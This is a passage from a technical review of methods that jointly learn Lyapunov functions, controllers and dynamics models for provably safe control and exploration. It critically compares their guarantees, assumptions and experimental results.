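Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, train without counterexamples. They take the actual velocity $F(x)$ of the closed loop and construct a second, artificial system that is always stable. Let $q$ be the direction in which $v$ rises fastest, and let $\omega(x) > 0$ be the speed at which the state should move against it. The artificial velocity is

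$$\hat F(x) = F(x) - q\,e(x),\qquad e(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; q^\top F(x) + \omega(x)\bigr).$$

If the real system already moves against $q$ fast enough, $e$ is zero and the velocity is unchanged. Otherwise, the correction removes exactly the excess velocity. For example, with $v = x^2$ at $x = 0.5$, an actual velocity of 0.1 and $\omega = 0.2$ give $e = 0.3$ and an artificial velocity of −0.2. Training adjusts $v$, $\omega$ and the policy to make $e$ small, so that the real system resembles the artificial one.

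The policy adds a correction to a linear controller wherever that controller alone doesn't lower $v$ fast enough. Near the target, the correction vanishes faster than the linear part, so the policy keeps the linear controller's local stability.

Pauli and Barreau prove that the real system is stable from every starting state if $e(x) < \omega(x)$ everywhere outside a small ball where local stability is already certain. This condition is equivalent to the ordinary decrease condition because $\omega$ is positive, so $e < \omega$ holds exactly when $q^\top F < 0$, which means that $v$ decreases. The surrogate simplifies training but leaves the verification problem unchanged, and Pauli and Barreau don't carry out the verification.

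The tests used two two-dimensional systems, a cubic example and a Van der Pol oscillator, with 12 starting states inside the training box and 12 outside it. On the cubic example, the linear quadratic regulator brought the system back from 8 of the 24 states, while the learned policy did so from all 24 with each of five seeds. Two classical constructions that start from a known control Lyapunov function also succeeded from all 24. Such a function is easy to write down for both systems, so the tests don't show how well the method works when none is known.

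The policy has no limit on its actions. On the oscillator, one setting of $\omega$ produced a peak input above 8,600, compared with 17 for the regulator. Reducing $\omega$ far from the target lowered the peak to 29 but increased the settling time from 6.0 to 12.6 seconds. A check of the decrease condition on a grid, again without a Lipschitz margin, found violations only near the target.

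## Joint learning when the dynamics must be learned from data

When the equations of motion are learned from data, a verifier can check only the learned equations. A proof about them also holds for the real machine if it has a large enough margin to cover the model's error.

### What a certificate for a model needs

Let $\hat f$ be the learned model, and suppose its prediction of the next state is off by at most $e$ at every relevant state and action. The values of $v$ at the predicted and the true next state then differ by at most $L_v e$, so

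$$v(\hat f(x,\pi(x))) - v(x) < -L_v e \quad\text{implies}\quad v(f(x,\pi(x))) < v(x).$$

In continuous time, $e$ bounds the error in the velocity, and the verifier must show that $\dot v < -L_v e$ under the model. The Gaussian-process test uses the same condition but replaces $e$ with $\beta\sigma$, which varies with the state.

As in the grid test, the margin makes the test fail near the target, but with a learned model the real system may in fact not converge to the target. Suppose the model is $\dot x = -x$ and the real system is the earlier $\dot x = -x + 0.05$, which settles at 0.05. The model error is $e = 0.05$, so for $v = x^2$ with the local slope $2|x|$ the margin is $0.1|x|$, and the test certifies only the states with $|x|$ above 0.05. Certifying convergence to the target itself requires an error bound that vanishes there. For example, if the error is at most $\kappa|x|$, the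 margin is $2\kappa x^2$, and the test passes right up to the target for any $\kappa$ below 1.

### An error bound from the density of the data

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou et al., 2022) extends the train-and-falsify loop to unknown dynamics. The method trains one neural network to model the dynamics, uses that model to train a policy and a Lyapunov function, and checks the result with a verifier.

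Lipschitz constants supply the error bound. Take any state and action, and go to the nearest measurement, at most $\tau$ away. On the way, the true dynamics change by at most $L_f\tau$ and the network's prediction by at most $L_{\hat f}\tau$. If the network misses each measured value by at most $\alpha$, then

$$e \le \alpha + (L_f + L_{\hat f})\,\tau.$$

This is the same argument as for the grid, except that the points are now measurements. Checking a grid point takes a fraction of a millisecond of computing, but a measurement takes time on the machine. With $\alpha = 0.001$, both Lipschitz constants equal to 1 and $\tau = 0.01$, the bound is 0.021. A pendulum has two state coordinates and one action, so a regular grid with this covering radius has 27 million points. At one measurement per second, measuring them all would take more than ten months.

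A Gaussian process can give a tighter error bound because it assumes more than a Lipschitz constant. Take a squared exponential kernel with variance and length scale 1, and a norm bound of $B_g = 1$. Any function that satisfies this bound has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Suppose the learner has exact measurements at distance 0.1 on either side of an input, and both values are the same. The Lipschitz constant alone still allows an error of 0.1 at that input. The norm bound also rules out a sharp peak between two nearby measurements. The Gaussian process gives $\sigma \approx 0.007$ at the input, so the error is at most about 0.007.

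Noise widens this difference. Since $\alpha$ compares the network with the recorded values, the largest measurement error adds directly to $e$, and more data don't reduce it. A Gaussian process averages the noise out, but its band holds only with high probability, while the Lipschitz bound is certain to hold if its constants are right. Data can confirm neither $L_f$ nor $B_g$, although an engineer can more easily work out a limit on $L_f$ than on $B_g$ from the physics of the machine.

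A single error bound $e$ for the whole domain must also hold where data are scarcest. The learner therefore needs measurements everywhere, including at states from which the machine may not return, before it can certify any region. The Gaussian-process band is narrow near data, so a learner can first certify a small region and then enlarge it using data collected inside it.

In their stability theorem, Zhou and colleagues prove that some neural Lyapunov function, learned and verified on the model, also satisfies the Lyapunov conditions for the true dynamics outside a small ball. Inside the ball, they assume a quadratic Lyapunov function. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the neural function, so for any particular $v$ the proof comes from the verifier's check with the margin.

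### Known functions with unknown coefficients

Far fewer data are enough if the learner knows the form of the equations. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that

$$\dot x = A\,Z(x,u),$$

where $Z$ is a known list of functions and $A$ an unknown matrix. For the pendulum, the acceleration is a weighted sum of $\sin\theta$, $\dot\theta$ and $u$. Three exact measurements determine the three weights, as long as none of the measurements is redundant. The model error is then zero, and a certificate for the model is a certificate for the machine.

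The weights are the same everywhere, so all three measurements could come from the initial safe set. Data from near the target would then determine the dynamics far away, so the learner would not have to expand its region step by step.

Hu and colleagues then train a neural policy and a neural Lyapunov function together, adding counterexamples as they go. A verifier proves the decrease condition outside a small ball around the target, and an analysis of the linearised system covers the ball, which together guarantee convergence to the target. The policy ends in a tanh function scaled to the motor's range, so its output stays within the motor's torque limits. If the data contain errors, many matrices $A$ fit the data, and the conditions must hold for all of them.

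The list $Z$ must include every function that appears in the real dynamics, though it may also include others. If the pendulum's hinge sticks at low speeds and $Z$ has no term for this, the certificate can be false. A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel could learn such a term from data if the term isn't too abrupt.

### Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning

Gallieri, Salehian and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, designed a loop that learns all three parts, the model, the policy and the Lyapunov function, and collects its data inside the learned safe set. It starts from a policy that is already safe:

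1. Fit a model to all the data so far.
2. Train $v$ and a safe level $c$ on the model.
3. Train the policy on the model, alternating with step 2.
4. Test the result on random states. If it fails, keep the previous policy.
5. Explore inside the tested level set and return to step 1.

The model is a recurrent neural network that predicts the mean and standard deviation of the state's rate of change. Neural networks often underestimate their uncertainty for inputs unlike any in their data, so training pushes the standard deviation towards a fixed maximum at background states away from the data. Training also penalises any increase in the standard deviation at the training data, compared with the previous model. Without this penalty, retrained models sometimes predicted larger standard deviations than earlier ones, which could shrink the safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid the same problem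 by intersecting old and new intervals, but that works only if every interval is valid, and Gallieri and colleagues concede that most neural networks do not reliably give valid intervals.

The Lyapunov candidate is

$$v(x) = x^\top\bigl(\varepsilon I + N(x)^\top N(x)\bigr)x + \psi(x),$$

where $N(x)$ is a matrix that a neural network computes from the state, and $\psi$ is a penalty, never negative, for leaving the usual operating range. The formula makes $v$ positive everywhere except at the target.

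To train $v$, the learner surrounds each predicted next state with a diamond-shaped set of possible next states. It evaluates $v$ at the corners, four for a pendulum, and penalises the state if the highest value isn't far enough below $v(x)$. The true maximum may lie between the corners, so the learner also shifts the diamond at random during training. Training $v$ this way needs only one step of the model, whereas Richards and colleagues label their states using long simulations. The policy minimises a running cost plus the worst value of $v$ at the next state, with a further penalty that grows without limit as this value approaches $c$.

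Step 4 searches for two levels of $v$ that satisfy two conditions. At sampled states between the levels, $v$ must not rise, and from sampled states below the lower level, the next state must stay below the upper one. Even if the test covered every state, it would show only that a system starting below the upper level stays there. Because the test allows $v$ to remain constant, a policy that never changes the state would pass.

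To explore, the learner picks the action that best combines high expected information with a low worst-case $v$ at the next state. The safety theorem multiplies two probabilities: that the model's band contains the true next state, and that the system can't leave the level set under the model. If both are 99 percent, the next step is about 98 percent likely to be safe. If the risks at different steps were independent, a run of 100 steps would be safe only 13 percent of the time. Sampling doesn't supply the second probability, because 5,000 sampled states that all pass only show, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 0.06 percent of the set fails.

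| Part of the method | What supports it |
|---|---|
| $v$ is positive away from the target | proof, from the formula |
| The model's band contains the true next state | assumption, with cross-validation as a check |
| $v$ does not rise between the two levels | random samples |
| The system stays below the upper level | random samples |
| The next exploratory step is safe | theorem, given the two probabilities |
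| The safe set grows with more data | simulation |

Gallieri and colleagues tested the parts separately on a simulated pendulum that can't recover from beyond 60 degrees, and left the complete loop to future work. The safe set grew as the data increased from 10,000 to 90,000 points, then stopped growing while still smaller than it could have been. The data came from running the initial controller with random changes to the starting state and the action, and the size of these changes doubled after every 10,000 points. By the third batch, the standard deviation of the starting states was 0.4, while the method keeps the angle below 0.3. The experiment shows that more data can enlarge the set, but not that data from inside the set are enough to enlarge it.

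The sampled test used 5,000 states and ran on the simulator itself, so it did not depend on the model's uncertainty. In a separate test of exploration, one run of 50,000 steps covered about 67 percent of the area that a semi-random strategy with no safety guarantee covered in 50 runs of 1,000 steps, each from a fresh start.

### Filtering each action

A learner can also leave the policy unverified and correct its actions one at a time. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* does this for its known linear model with a learned error, $\dot x = Ax + Bu + g(x)$. The Lyapunov function is a fixed quadratic one from the linear regulator. At each step, the program looks for the action closest to the regulator's that satisfies

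$$\nabla v\cdot\bigl(Ax + Bu + \mu(x)\bigr) + \beta\,\sigma(x)\,\|\nabla v\| + \lambda v(x) \le 0.$$

Since $g$ doesn't depend on the action $u$, the left-hand side is a linear function of $u$ plus a constant. A small quadratic program finds the action fast enough for real-time control.

The certified set contains every state where some allowed action satisfies the condition. According to the paper's theorem, the system never leaves this set. The proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap, because an action that lowers $v$ can still take the system to a state where no allowed action lowers it. The argument works for a level set of $v$ that lies entirely inside the certified set. The program may violate the condition at a penalty so that it always has a solution, but the theorem covers only steps that satisfy the condition.

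A variant of the program includes a reward for uncertainty, meant to favor informative actions. But the reward depends only on the current state, so it is the same for every action and does not affect which one is chosen. The exploration comes from separately choosing uncertain states as targets.

In a two-dimensional test, the certified set grew by 27.7 percent over 12 rounds without a constraint violation. Nearly all the growth came in the fourth round, when the set went from 3,900 to 4,958 grid states. In the first three rounds, the model's nominal 95 percent intervals contained only 37 percent of the true values. The guarantee used intervals of about 2.54 standard deviations, which are less than a third wider. The system stayed safe in these rounds, but the guarantee's assumption that its intervals contained the true values was almost certainly false.

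The second test was a simulated process with three connected water tanks. Over five rounds and about 2,000 seconds, all levels stayed within their limits, while in a run without the filter one level briefly fell below its limit. The exact Gaussian process took 66.5 seconds per prediction, too slow for a controller that acts every second. A sparse approximation that summarises the data in 20 points took 0.028 seconds. Its intervals contained 94.5 percent of the true values overall, but only 83.5 percent for the second tank.

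Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, learn the Lyapunov function as well. Their system is a robot arm that follows a moving reference. A classical adaptive controller does most of the work, a neural policy adds a limited torque, and a neural network estimates friction and other effects missing from the equations. The filter requires $v$ to fall at a rate of at least $\alpha v$. In terms of the torque vector $u$, this is a single linear condition $b^\top u \le c$, and the smallest correction that satisfies it is

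$$u_{\text{safe}} = u - \frac{\max(0,\; b^\top u - c)}{\|b\|^2}\,b.$$

To account for a model error of at most $e$, they replace $c$ with $c - L_v e$, which gives the transfer condition from above. Their theorem then gives exponential convergence on the real arm. But with any model error, the stricter condition can't hold at the target, because $v$ has its minimum there, so $b$ and $c are both zero and the condition becomes $0 \le -L_v e$. The filter can then at best bring the arm into a neighbourhood of the target.

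The margin also increases the tracking error. In tests on an arm with two joints and a payload of 0.4 kg (the centre of the range that mattered most in training), the method without the margin had a lower error than the adaptive controller alone, by 41 percent with normal friction and 24 percent with strong friction. With a margin of 0.5, its error was 6 and 13 percent higher than the adaptive controller's. The paper's cautious estimate of $L_v$ is about 600, so this margin would cover a model error of less than 0.001.

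The version without the margin has no guarantee for the real arm, and it failed. With no payload and normal friction, its average tracking error was 22 radians, compared with 0.5 for the adaptive controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this to the division by $\|b\|^2$, which turns a small violation into a huge torque when $b$ is close to zero.

They also bound the chance that the learned $v$ fails between sampled states, but the error in this bound shrinks only as $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ with $N$ samples. For the ten-dimensional state of the two-joint arm, reducing this error tenfold takes a trillion times as many samples. On a simulated seven-joint arm, the whole system trained without diverging, and its tracking error was 1.7 percent above that of a controller with the exact model.

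### Staying within constraints

A machine can satisfy its constraints forever without approaching a target, as the one-dimensional example does under $u = 0$. Methods that guarantee only constraint satisfaction don't need a Lyapunov function, so their safe sets don't have to be level sets of one.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* works with finitely many states and actions. Its model assigns to each state-action pair a set of possible next states that includes the true one. A feasible zone is a set of pairs whose states all satisfy the constraints, and from which every possible next state has at least one action that is also in the zone. Each round has two steps:

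1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every pair in the zone, record the true next states, and use the Lipschitz constant to rule out next states elsewhere.

The method discards a next state if some other pair has no possible next state close enough to be consistent with it. This test never discards the true next state, but it may keep impossible ones. The method uses this simpler test because nobody knows a fast algorithm for ruling out every impossible next state.

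The zone can't shrink, because removing possible next states leaves the old zone feasible. With finitely many pairs, the process must stop. It stops when it can neither improve the model within the current zone nor enlarge the zone with the current model, which the paper calls an equilibrium. The proof assumes exact measurements, and the machine must be able to start from any state.

For a double integrator, the final zone covered all of the largest zone possible under the true dynamics. It covered 96 percent for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle and 52 percent for a pendulum. These results depend heavily on the Lipschitz constant. The true constant for the double integrator is 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, the method still found the whole zone, but with 2.00 it found about 1 percent. Neighbouring pairs are one grid step apart, so with a constant of 2 even an exact measurement leaves an uncertainty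 of radius 2 at the next pair. The initial model's uncertainty had the same radius, so the measurement added little. Learning stops when one grid step adds more uncertainty than a measurement removes, which also happens with the 2017 oracle on a coarse grid.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) requires, from the start, a backup policy and an invariant set that the system never leaves under that policy. Before each action of the learned policy, a Gaussian-process model predicts where the system would go if it took that action and then followed the backup policy for $N$ steps. The prediction for each step is an ellipsoid of likely states. If all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies in the invariant set, the system takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy.

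Unlike the certificates of 2016 and 2017, this guarantee allows for random disturbances. If each check has a risk of at most $\epsilon_t$, the total risk over a run is at most the sum of these bounds. With $\epsilon_t = 10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, the run is safe with probability at least 90 percent. The theorem also requires a valid Gaussian-process band and treats every predicted distribution as normal.

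The ellipsoids are too small because their size comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution. For $\epsilon_t = 10^{-4}$, they extend 3.72 standard deviations, which in eleven dimensions contains only about 76 percent of a normal distribution, not 99.99 percent. The check still limits the risk of crossing any one flat boundary at any one predicted step to $\epsilon_t$. But these risks add up over many boundaries and a long recovery, and the stated bound does not account for this.

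In all ten test environments, the shielded policy was safe in every run at the end of training. It violated constraints early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated, so data collection was not safe throughout. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with eleven observed state coordinates, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant overrides to the backup policy and its small invariant set.

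### Four properties compared

None of these methods combines all four properties in the table with a complete proof. The 2017 loop of Berkenkamp and colleagues comes closest, since it recomputes $v$ from the current model and certifies each new policy before the machine explores with it. But it doesn't train $v$ to enlarge the region, and its proof depends on a valid confidence band and a grid.

| Method | Unknown dynamics | Changing policy | Learned Lyapunov function | Safe data collection with proof |
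|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no, needs data from the whole domain |
| Hu and colleagues | only the coefficients | yes | yes | no, uses existing data |
| Gallieri and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | one step at a time, with sampled checks |
| *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes* | all but the linear part | yes, through the filter | no, fixed quadratic | sketch with a gap |
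| Cirrincione and Fagiolini | friction and other missing effects | yes | yes | no, the error bound is an estimate |
| *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model* | yes, within known sets | yes, inside the zone | none | yes, for constraints only |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | yes, but with a known backup policy and invariant set | yes | none | for constraints only, once the model is calibrated |
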